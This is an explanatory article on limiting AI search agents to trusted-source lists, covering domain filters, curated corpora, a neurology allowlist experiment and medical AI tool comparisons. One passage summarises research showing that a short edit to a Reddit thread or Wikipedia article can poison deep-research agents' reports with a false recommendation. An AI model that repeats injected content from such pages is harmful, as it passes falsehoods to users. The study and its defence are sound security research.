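# Restricting AI agents to trusted sources, and who decides which sources count

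## How an AI agent finds its sources and what a trusted-source list changes

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps on its own, such as searching the web, opening pages and writing a report from them. By default it can use anything a search engine returns, from government statistics and newspapers to marketing copy and forum comments. A trusted-source list might limit it to a dozen medical journals, a single legal database or eighty websites. The agent then answers only from those sources, or at least favours them.

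An allowlist names the only sources an agent may use, while a blocklist names the sources it may not use and permits the rest. Other lists give each source a score for trustworthiness. The term "source list" covers all of these, and the curator is the person or body that decides what goes on one.

A test in Iceland shows why institutions want trusted-source lists. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, ahead of the country's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming membership talks. Five experts reviewed answers written by a language model. In 65 of the 187 reviewed answers that drew on the open web (35%), they flagged at least one cited source, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. How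 fluent an answer was and how well it fitted the question did not indicate whether its sources were sound.

With a trusted-source list, a curator rather than the agent judges which sources are reliable. The curator may judge badly, stop updating the list or have interests of their own. The list may also leave out the only source that has the answer.

### From question to cited answer

When a user describes her diabetes and asks how doctors use the drug semaglutide, the model either answers from memory or requests a search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the knowledge is stable. Models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several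 models the same 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A trusted-source list governs only what the agent retrieves, so even the strictest allowlist has no effect when the model answers from memory.

If the model searches, it condenses the user's prompt into a short query. In the chat records that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 users, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Agents usually send more than one query per prompt; the median was two for Claude and four for Grok, xAI's assistant. ChatGPT and Grok sent several queries at once, while Claude sent them one at a time so that each could build on the previous results. Anthropic says the usual number is one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things.

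A search engine then returns a ranked list of results. The research agent in *DeepPlanner* (2025) receives ten, each with a title, a web address and a short extract, and opens the ones that look worth reading. Its browsing tool loads a page one segment at a time, so the agent need not read all of it, and keeps a summary of whatever is relevant to the query. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* lists separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. The agent may then search again based on what it has read.

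Finally, the model writes its answer and cites a selection of its sources. OpenAI also offers developers a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Amani and colleagues traced a fair number of claims to search results that the agent had retrieved but never cited. No search result supported some other claims, which probably came from the model's memory and scored poorly for factual accuracy.

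Products sold as "deep research" run this loop for longer. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such agents, divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT users can edit the plan before the research starts and change the permitted sources while it runs.

An AI agent often starts with a guess and searches for support, rather than reading documents first and then forming an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model in that analysis, more than half the queries came from the model's own reasoning and the rest from pages it had retrieved. Even when an agent retrieved a document that supported the right answer, it used that document less than a third of the time. A trusted-source list can therefore improve the documents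 an agent retrieves without ensuring that it uses them.

### Where a list can act

The earliest point at which sources can be restricted is before any search. The curator assembles a fixed collection of documents, called a curated corpus, and the tool searches that instead of the web. Most such tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents that match a question and having the model answer from them. In a common design, software converts the question and each document into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gives the model the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's.

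Evrópuvefur has a corpus of this kind, an archive of 742 answers by 87 expert contributors. About 670 of the answers are relevant to the EU. When Einarsson and colleagues restricted the model to this archive, the experts flagged far fewer sources, and only for being out of date. The contributors had stopped writing in 2013, so the archive had little on the events of 2026, and the model declined to answer where the archive fell short. Users can also connect a corpus that somebody else maintains. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* listed the data services FactSet, PitchBook and Scholar Gateway as examples.

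Later in the process, a domain filter includes or excludes search results by site. A domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as who.int for the World Health Organization. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100. OpenAI's sample code for a question about semaglutide allows five medical sites, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the research index PubMed, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic's tool accepts an allowlist or a blocklist but rejects a request that contains both. Google Cloud's Google Search tool lets developers exclude up to 2,000 domains and list up to 20 as "preferred", a misleading label because the tool restricts results to those domains.

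With AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), Amazon's cloud business announced a filter in August 2026 that works on two levels. An administrator sets lists for the organisation, and the agent can attach further lists to each search. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* gives the rule for combining them. If A is the administrator's allowlist and R is the agent's, the search covers only the domains on both:

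permitted domains = A ∩ R

Suppose the administrator allows a.com, b.com and c.com, and the agent requests b.com, c.com and d.com. The tool searches only b.com and c.com, and silently drops d.com. It also excludes any domain on either the administrator's or the agent's blocklist. The agent can therefore narrow the administrator's choice but never widen it. A domain filter also discards any result whose domain the tool cannot recognise, and a date filter discards pages without a recognisable date.

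A less strict kind of list gives some sources priority without excluding the rest. In ChatGPT deep research, the user enters a set of websites and can turn on a switch labelled "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search". If the switch is off, OpenAI limits the research to those sites.

A graded list with a cut-off score works like an allowlist rather than a preference. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that looks up each retrieved document's domain in a large set of trust ratings. One version keeps the top three relevant documents that score at least 0.7. Unrated domains get zero, so the cut-off excludes unknown sites along with those known to be unreliable.

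A trusted-source list is weakest in the prompt, because the model may not follow it. A developer can write the trusted domains into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted domains to the prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went elsewhere.

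That result seems at odds with *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 agent systems on everyday research tasks and scored them between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1 for following instructions. But that score averages over many kinds of instruction, and the Icelandic prompt told the model to prefer the listed domains, not to use them exclusively. There is probably a simpler reason as well. A model can cite only what the search engine returns, so if listed sites seldom appear in the results, even a model that follows the instruction has few of them to cite. A filter inside the search tool changes which results the model receives.

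Developers can mistake an instruction to the model for a filter, because both may contain the same list of domains. In one AWS example, a company serves 200 customers, each with a different source policy. The sample code writes the customer's domains into the prompt and tells the model to attach them to every search. AWS warns that this "isn't hard enforcement", since the model may fail to attach them. The secure version puts the domains in the administrator's allowlist or has the developer's own software add them to each search.

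Developers use domain filters for security as well as reliability. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* suggests an allowlist as one way to reduce the risk that an agent leaks private data to an outside site.

| Where the list acts | Example | Who sets it | Can the agent retrieve other sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search (curated corpus) | Evrópuvefur's archive | The institution that runs the service | No |
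| On the results (domain filter) | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Amazon's developer tools | The developer or the employer | No |
| On the results (named sites only) | ChatGPT deep research, full-web search off | The user | No |
| In the ranking (preference) | ChatGPT deep research, full-web search on | The user | Yes |
| In the prompt (request) | Evrópuvefur's web-search mode | The developer or the user | Yes |

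These parties can overrule one another. An employer's administrator can restrict which domains Claude searches across the whole organisation, or switch search off, and the organisation's developers then work within that limit. The AI company decides which controls are available to all of them and how many domains a list can hold. Its choice of search engine also affects what an agent cites when nobody has set a list.

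### When a list helps and when it hurts

Whether a list makes answers more accurate depends above all on coverage, the share of questions that the permitted sources can answer. An invented example shows how much. Suppose an agent with the open web answers 80% of questions correctly. Restricted to a list, it gets 92% right on the questions that the listed sources cover and 60% on the rest, where it has to manage with loosely related documents and its own memory. If c is the coverage, the restricted agent's overall accuracy is

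92c + 60(1 − c) = 60 + 32c

At 70% coverage this comes to 82.4%, and the list wins. At 50% it comes to 76%, and the list does harm, although every source on it is as good as before. The break-even point is where 60 + 32c = 80, which gives a coverage of 62.5%. (Researchers in neurology have run the real comparison, with a list on and off.)

The break-even point is quite sensitive to how often the agent answers uncovered questions correctly. If it got 40% of them right instead of 60%, the list would need to cover 77% of questions to break even. If it got 70% right, the list would need to cover only 45%.

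An agent that finds nothing useful on its trusted-source list may do worse than if it had not searched at all. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on difficult research questions with a fixed library of documents, after removing every document that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or misleading. Without search, the models found the right answer within four attempts on 26.1% of questions on average. When they searched the stripped library, the average fell to 6.2%, and all six models did worse. The questions were unusually hard and the remaining documents included deliberate near misses, so the size of the drop does not carry over to a well-kept medical or legal corpus, though the direction may.

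A tool can avoid the problem by declining to answer, as Evrópuvefur's did. In the invented example at 70% coverage, a tool that answered only the covered questions would get 64.4% of all questions right and 5.6% wrong, and leave 30% unanswered. A tool using the open web would get 80% right and 20% wrong. The tool that declines is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. It is therefore probably the better choice for someone checking a drug dose, but probably not for someone planning a holiday.

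The agent could also use the listed sites when they have an answer and the open web when they don't. If it could tell the two cases apart perfectly, and still answered 80% of the uncovered questions correctly from the open web, accuracy at 70% coverage would reach 88.4%. That potential gain is the appeal of prioritising listed sites instead of restricting research to them. But those are big assumptions, and with the whole web open, poor sources can displace good ones even on questions the list covers.

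Coverage also depends on who is asking and when. The Icelandic archive covered many of the public's questions in 2013 but fewer in 2026, though nobody had removed any text from it.

### A trusted domain is not a trusted page

Most of these controls work on domains because software can check a domain easily. But users need true claims, and an agent restricted to approved domains can still give them false ones for several reasons.

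A site can hold pages of very different quality. A newspaper's domain carries investigations and opinion columns, and a university's may carry published research and students' personal pages. In OpenAI's tool, allowing a domain also allows its subdomains, so one entry may admit far more than the curator intended. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that a search filter can be narrower, naming a section of a site such as example.com/blog. The separate tool that opens pages matches only on the domain, so an entry there that names a section never matches anything.

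Anyone can write on some of the best-known sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents repeatedly use the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles on a topic, and that a short addition to one such page could put a false recommendation in the agents' reports. Excluding all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. A curator deciding whether to list Wikipedia therefore has to weigh its large amount of useful material against the risk that its latest editor has added something false.

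A carefully written page can contain a wrong sentence, and a model can introduce an error when it summarises a correct one. A citation to a respected journal shows where the agent looked, but the reader still has to open the article to learn whether it supports the claim. A trusted-source list also excludes correct statements that appear on sites no curator has reviewed.

### Three further costs

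Anyone who tests a tool with enough questions will notice gaps in its coverage. Other drawbacks of a source list are harder to detect because they involve how the list affects the sources on it and who controls the list over time.

Entrenched authority is the advantage that trusted sources gain because being on the list brings them more use, more links and a stronger reputation. A newer source of equal quality then has fewer readers and citations, which makes it harder for that source to get onto the list.

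Stale consensus is a position that listed sources still state even though the evidence no longer supports it. An agent that reads only those sources will repeat the old position, with citations, until the sources or the list changes.

Capture means that a party controls a source list, or a source on it, and uses that control for its own commercial or political ends. The party can remove its critics from the list or rewrite what a listed source publishes. The agent's answers will then shift, while its citations look as respectable as before.

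## A neurology experiment that switched the list on and off

In March 2025, neurologists at University Hospital Düsseldorf measured how much an allowlist, also called a whitelist, improves an AI search tool. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, 2025), they asked three models the same 130 questions, once with the open web available and once with an allowlist of two sites. The models, prompts and day were the same in both settings, so any consistent difference in the answers should come from the list.

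The models were Sonar, Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, all from Perplexity, a company that sells AI web search. The allowlist contained aan.com and neurology.org. The first is the website of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), a professional society that publishes treatment guidelines, and the second hosts the AAN's journals. Half the questions asked for facts, and half described a patient and asked what to do. Each model answered every question four times in each setting, because its answers vary between attempts. For comparison, Masanneck put the same questions to OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians that searches only biomedical literature. The experiment produced 3,640 answers in total.

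Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which model or setting had produced it. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an inaccurate one with gaps or small errors that could mislead, and 0 for a wrong one, which included very incomplete or potentially harmful answers. A senior neurologist settled their disagreements, which were fairly rare.

| Model | Correct on the open web | Correct with the allowlist | Mean gain on the 0–2 scale (95% interval) | Answers short of correct, out of 520 |
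|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) | 206, then 114 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 105, then 64 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 98, then 57 |

OpenEvidence got 82.5% right. It gave identical answers on repeat attempts, probably from a cache, so its 520 answers provide little more evidence than 130 would.

All three Perplexity models did better on factual questions than on patient cases, whether the list was on or off. An allowlist can lead a model to the right guideline, but the model still has to apply it to the patient.

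### Why the weakest model gained most

Sonar gained 18 percentage points, while Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro gained 8 each. Most of that gap is because Sonar had more room to improve. Turning the list on reduced the number of answers that were not correct by 45% for Sonar, 39% for Sonar-Pro and 42% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, so the three models benefited about equally in proportion.

They differed in which errors went away. On the open web Sonar gave 61 wrong answers out of 520 (11.7%), and the list cut that rate by about a third. In the two stronger models the rate hardly moved. The grading scale allows a check on this, because with scores of 2, 1 and 0

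mean score = 1 + share correct − share wrong

In both stronger models the share of correct answers rose by 0.079 and the mean score by 0.08, so the share of wrong answers must have changed by less than about one percentage point. On balance, the list turned inaccurate answers into correct ones but barely changed the number of wrong ones, which are the most worrying for a doctor.

Masanneck suggests that weaker models benefit most from a cleaner pool of sources because they no longer have to sort good pages from bad ones. The citation data fit this explanation. When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog, a news site or a general health portal, the odds of a higher grade were half as large (odds ratio 0.50, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.66). When it cited an AAN source, they were about twice as large (2.18, 1.64 to 2.89). If an answer otherwise had a 60% chance of being correct,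 these ratios would put the chance at 43% with a nonprofessional source and 77% with an AAN source. In Sonar-Pro, only AAN citations made a significant difference, and in Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source did.

These odds ratios are correlations, however. A model may use a blog because the question is obscure, and it might have got that question wrong anyway. Comparing results with the list on and off avoids this problem because the questions are the same in both settings.

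The two cheaper products also allow a rough comparison between using better sources and using more sources. Sonar and Sonar-Pro ran on the same underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but Sonar-Pro could take in more text and so more sources. Sonar with the allowlist scored 78%, nearly as high as Sonar-Pro on the open web.

### An answer key from the listed source

The 130 questions came from an earlier paper by the same group. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, chose 13 recent AAN guidelines, picked five clinical points from each and wrote two questions on every point. The guidelines also determined which answers counted as correct, and the AAN publishes both the guidelines and the sites on the allowlist. The experiment therefore measured agreement with the AAN, and unsurprisingly a model agrees with the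 AAN more often when it can read only the AAN's sites.

Agreement with a guideline is still useful. The errors that Masanneck and colleagues found in the earlier paper included a 2010 brain death protocol that no longer matched AAN guidance and a temperature requirement of 32°C, instead of 36°C, for diagnosing brain death. Access to the current guideline should prevent mistakes like these. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 60% of the questions correctly from memory and 87% when it could search the 13 guidelines. Masanneck and colleagues concede that this set-up "may be slightly biased", since the model could search the exact documents on which the questions were based.

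Political fact-checking offers a more extreme case. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-step scale of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. They scored the ratings with F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels and reaches 1 when every label is right. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and web search helped only moderately. When the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the correct answer, so the models mostly had to find the right summary and copy the label. That is useful when a politician repeats an old claim, but it doesn't show how well a model would judge a new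 one.

The neurology questions were harder than that, since no guideline page directly answered a patient case. More seriously, the Düsseldorf design could not have detected a mistaken or outdated guideline. Suppose a new trial had overturned the AAN's advice on five of the 130 questions. A model restricted to AAN sites would repeat the old advice and be marked right, while a model that found the trial on the open web would be marked wrong. The error would count as a gain of almost four percentage points for the allowlist, about half the gain Masanneck measured in the stronger models.

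Masanneck acknowledges the overlap between the questions and the list, and gives three reasons to think it doesn't explain the gains. The questions partly paraphrased the guidelines, no model came close to a perfect score, and OpenEvidence did similarly well with a much broader literature. The paraphrasing and the imperfect scores suggest the models weren't simply copying text, but they don't show whether the text was right.

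OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, close to what the two stronger Perplexity models scored on the open web and below what they scored with the allowlist. If professional sources in general had produced the gain, OpenEvidence should have benefited too. The comparison is weak, though, because OpenEvidence doesn't disclose its underlying model and its differences from the two restricted models were not statistically significant.

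*Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) later tested another specialist tool on the 130 questions. The tool, Prof. Valmed, is a chatbot certified in Europe as a medical device, and it answers from a large curated database of guidelines, regulators' documents and clinical studies. It got 76.2% right, about as many as Sonar with the two-site allowlist and significantly fewer than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro with the same allowlist. A broad collection of respectable documents again did no better than two websites that matched the answer key. The score could also be due to an older underlying model, since Prof. Valmed reportedly builds on GPT-4.

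To help separate the explanations, Masanneck proposes keeping the AAN questions but restricting the models to European neurology guidelines. If accuracy still rose, the improvement would be due to trusted sources in general. If it didn't, the earlier improvement more likely came from the match between the list and the answer key. The result would need careful interpretation because American and European guidelines can differ, as Kirschner and colleagues point out, and a model might lose marks for advice that is correct in Germany.

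### Questions the list was sure to cover

Every question came from an AAN guideline, and the AAN publishes its guidelines on its own site, so coverage was 100%. Real users can't count on that, because a neurologist may well ask about a disease for which the AAN has no recent guideline.

Sonar-Pro scored 80% on the open web and 88% with the list. If these scores replace two of the invented figures in the earlier break-even calculation, the list would have to cover about 71% of questions to break even, instead of 62.5%. The 60% for uncovered questions is still a guess, because the experiment doesn't show what the restricted models do when the two sites have no answer.

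In the Iceland test, Einarsson and colleagues put the same 287 questions to Google's Gemini models with the old archive and with the open web. The archive's coverage was poor, and the models often declined to answer from it. As a result, reviewers judged that only 48.5% of the archive-based answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web-based ones.

Among the answers that addressed the question, reviewers rated 89% of those from the archive and 85% of those from the web as factually accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Multiplying each rate by the share of answers that addressed the question shows that about 43% of all archive answers and 78% of all web answers were both responsive and accurate. The archive's responsive answers were more polished, and reviewers would have published 87% of them with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web.

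This comparison avoids the circular answer key because the reviewers judged accuracy themselves instead of checking answers against the archive. But the reviewers, five social science students with a background in European affairs, could see which sources each answer cited, and their opinion of those sources may have influenced their grades. The questions the archive covered may also have been easier. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that the Düsseldorf gains apply to other subjects.

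### Newer models and an independent answer key

The models in the Düsseldorf experiment are now old. Even the strongest, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, ran on DeepSeek-R1, which its developer has since replaced several times. Newer models may have memorized more of the guidelines and be better at ignoring poor pages, in which case a list of trusted sources would help them less.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues found some support for this in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026). They gave five models 50 questions about oral cancer, with and without access to the German guideline on the disease. An automated judge graded the answers on a five-point scale without being told which had used the guideline. Access raised accuracy by 0.64 points on average (95% interval 0.47 to 0.80). The gain was significant in the three weaker models but not in DeepSeek-V3.2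 or GPT-5. Hallucinated content became rarer in all five models, including the two stronger ones, and fell from 42% of answers to 4% overall.

Neither figure measures how an allowlist compares with the open web, because the models without the guideline had no search. The answer key again came from the guideline.

The same study casts some doubt on blind grading. Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations from the answers and asked three experts to guess which ones had used the guideline. The experts were right 98.5% of the time. Masanneck reports no such check. AAN-only answers are probably harder to tell from open-web answers than from answers given from memory, but graders who recognised the AAN's wording may have scored those answers more generously.

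Few studies in this area have an independent answer key. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had one, though for a different task, finding factual errors in medical answers written by AI. Clinicians in mental health and prenatal care had marked the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked the claims in the answers against retrieved documents. It caught 25.6% of the errors with a curated corpus of 30.3 million passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and the clinical reference StatPearls, compared with 17.4% with Google results and 15.1% with Google Scholar. F1 was also higher with the curated corpus, at 35.2 out of 100 against 26.1 with Google.

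That result favours curation, and the test did not come from the listed sources. But the percentages appear to be based on only 86 errors, which would mean 22 were caught with the corpus and 15 with Google, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues also included Google partly to test a filter for domains such as .edu and .gov, so the experiment may have compared a strict list with a looser one rather than with the whole web.

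GPT-5.4 missed about three quarters of the errors even with the curated corpus. Much of the trouble was in matching passages to claims. A passage might be about the wrong group of patients, or mention the topic without confirming or contradicting the claim. Only 14.5% of the passages that the best search method retrieved were free of such faults.

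## Medical AI tools built on selected journals, compared with general-purpose models

OpenEvidence, the outside tool used for comparison in the neurology experiment, is an app that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. More than half of US physicians use it regularly, and they sent it 30 million questions in one month of 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026). UpToDate Expert AI is a rival from an older reference publisher. Both tools answer from a curated corpus, which both companies present as a reason to trust the answers. In mid-2026 two research teams compared such tools with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions.

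### What the two tools search

UpToDate is a clinical reference that is about 30 years old and has more than 3 million users. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, launched Expert AI in September 2025. The tool answers only from UpToDate's articles, which come from more than 7,000 clinicians, according to Wolters Kluwer (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reported that the tool cannot search the wider web. Wolters Kluwer therefore commissions the articles, decides what goes into the corpus and sells the tool.

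OpenEvidence relies mostly on other organisations' publications and has signed agreements to use the full text. According to OpenEvidence, one agreement covers everything the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and its sister journals have published since 1990. The JAMA Network, which belongs to the American Medical Association, supplies 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. Wiley has added hundreds more journals. The tool also includes treatment guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres.

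Neither company discloses its tool's base model, architecture or training method. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes OpenEvidence as a set of models for different clinical fields, with a "conductor" model that passes each question to one of them. OpenEvidence doesn't publish a version number, so an outsider who gets different answers to the same question in February and June can't tell whether the model, the corpus or both changed.

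### Who pays, and how agreements shape a corpus

Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate by subscription, without advertising. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians, and Hughes reported on 4 December 2026, in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, that hospitals can now also connect it to their patient record systems for free. Its money comes from advertisers and investors. Drug and device companies buy short video ads matched to what a doctor is searching for, and these brought in $100 million in 2025, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. OpenEvidence says ads appear on 5% of questions. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in January 2026, about 120 times its 2025 ad revenue, so they presumably expect it to earn far more from its users than it does now.

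Publishing agreements affect the answers because a tool can use only the text it has. Without a licence, it may have only the abstract of a paywalled article, which often leaves out the dose adjustment or patient group a doctor is asking about. Licensed journals therefore give the search software more passages to match, and it can pass over an equally good trial in an unlicensed journal even though no curator judged that trial to be worse.

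OpenEvidence's agreement with Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, took effect on 5 August 2026, a day after the publication of *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026). In the announcement, OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said the new content would give physicians deeper answers to a wider range of questions. If so, OpenEvidence's earlier answers to those questions were shallower because it lacked a contract, not because the research was weak.

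A rights holder can also gain some say over how a tool presents its work. According to OpenEvidence, NCCN ran its own quality check on the tool's cancer content. The check probably makes that content more faithful to NCCN's guidelines.

When OpenEvidence had agreements only with NEJM and JAMA, an expert interviewed for AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* worried that relying on two journal groups would bias the answers. The later agreements with Wiley and Springer Nature partly address that concern, but they don't help small journals that have no licensing department. NEJM and JAMA have also licensed their articles to a competitor (Abridge, 2026). Non-exclusive licences make it harder for one tool to monopolise the best research, but they may also put the same few publishers in every tool, which would entrench those publishers' authority.

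The more serious fear is that advertisers could influence the answers. None of the comparisons below tested for this, so it remains a suspicion based on the company's incentives. A test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask the tool about conditions with several competing drugs, before and after one manufacturer starts advertising, and count how often it recommends each drug.

A conflict of interest among the publishers is better documented. In October 2026 JAMA published an analysis of 271 million questions that clinicians had put to OpenEvidence. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company, as the medical site iamedicale.org pointed out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). The analysis described how doctors use the tool and didn't measure whether the answers were right. Still, a journal that earns money from a tool has a reason not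 to criticize it, and doctors would look to such journals for an independent assessment.

### The general-purpose models lead in *Nature Medicine*

On 12 June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, most of them at the New York hospital system NYU Langone. They compared the two medical tools with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three general-purpose models that had web search switched on.

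The models answered 500 questions from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. A third test used 100 real questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal version of GPT. This test also included the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results. Three clinicians from a group of twelve graded each answer without knowing which tool had written it, giving 1 to 4 points for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

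The general-purpose models led on all three tests. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the exam and HealthBench scores, and the journal's *Peer Review File* includes the clinicians' grades and the refusals.

| Tool | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real questions, 1–4 | Real questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 | 1–3% |
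| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 | 19% |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 | 6% |

Some of these leads are small. On MedQA, Claude answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. On the real questions, OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity. Its other three scores averaged about 3.37, if the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions. The NYU team concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The tools did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations.

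UpToDate's refusals are what one would expect from a closed corpus with incomplete coverage, and they may also account for its low score. The graders apparently scored refusals too, since the 1,800 gradings amount to three for every response from all six tools. If every refusal got the minimum of 1 point, the answers UpToDate did give would average (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81, or about 3.7, level with Gemini. That assumption is the most favourable to UpToDate, since a refusal might have earned a good mark for safety. Still, a doctor who prefers no answer to a poor one could reasonably rank the tools quite differently.

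### What the reviewers and the companies objected to

The first draft relied on the two public tests, with no real clinical questions or human graders. A single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the HealthBench answers. An anonymous reviewer objected that OpenAI had built the test, supplied the grader and made one of the leading models being compared. The reviewer also noted that the general-purpose models might have seen the public questions in training. Another complaint was that the team had queried the clinical tools by hand in a browser and the other models through programming interfaces, which can change the length and format of an answer.

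In response, the team added the 100 real questions, which had never been public, and replaced the single judge with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models being tested. The reviewer accepted this as an improvement but thought some circularity remained, and wanted the clinicians' grades to be the main evidence.

The earlier draft provides a partial check for bias in the judging. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported HealthBench scores of 97.0 for GPT-5 and 74.3 for OpenEvidence, a gap of 22.7 points. With the panel of judges and newer models, the gap was 25.4 points. Bias in GPT-4.1's judging alone therefore probably didn't create the gap, although all three models on the panel could give too much credit to answers like their own.

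OpenEvidence demanded that the journal retract the article and apologise. Spichak (2026) reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company accused the NYU researchers of failing to disclose that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool and been refused. The researchers stood by their results and said they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. Wolters Kluwer called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the team had published only some of the 100 questions. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed nevertheless found the part of the study using those 100 questions the most convincing. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that clinicians' ratings would tend to favour general-purpose models because they write more fluently.

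### OpenEvidence leads in Real-POCQi

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their test set, Real-POCQi, consists of 620 questions that physicians sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They had 149 US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with web search on for the general-purpose models. Each physician saw two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty and, on each of five dimensions, chose the better one or called them equal. The study did not include UpToDate.

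The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A tool scores zero if it wins as often as it loses. OpenEvidence was the only tool with a positive score on all five dimensions, and its lead ranged from 25 to 39 percentage points. The scores reflect which answers physicians preferred, not how often the answers were correct. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in about 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%.

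| OpenEvidence's win difference, in points | Text only (main result) | Citations shown | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 | 24.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 | 27.6 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 | 25.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 18.8 |

In the main result, OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, the dimension most relevant to trusted-source lists. But the physicians in that comparison saw no citations, so they could judge the sources only from what an answer mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. In a separate group of 49 physicians who did see the citations, the lead on source quality was larger, at 59 points.

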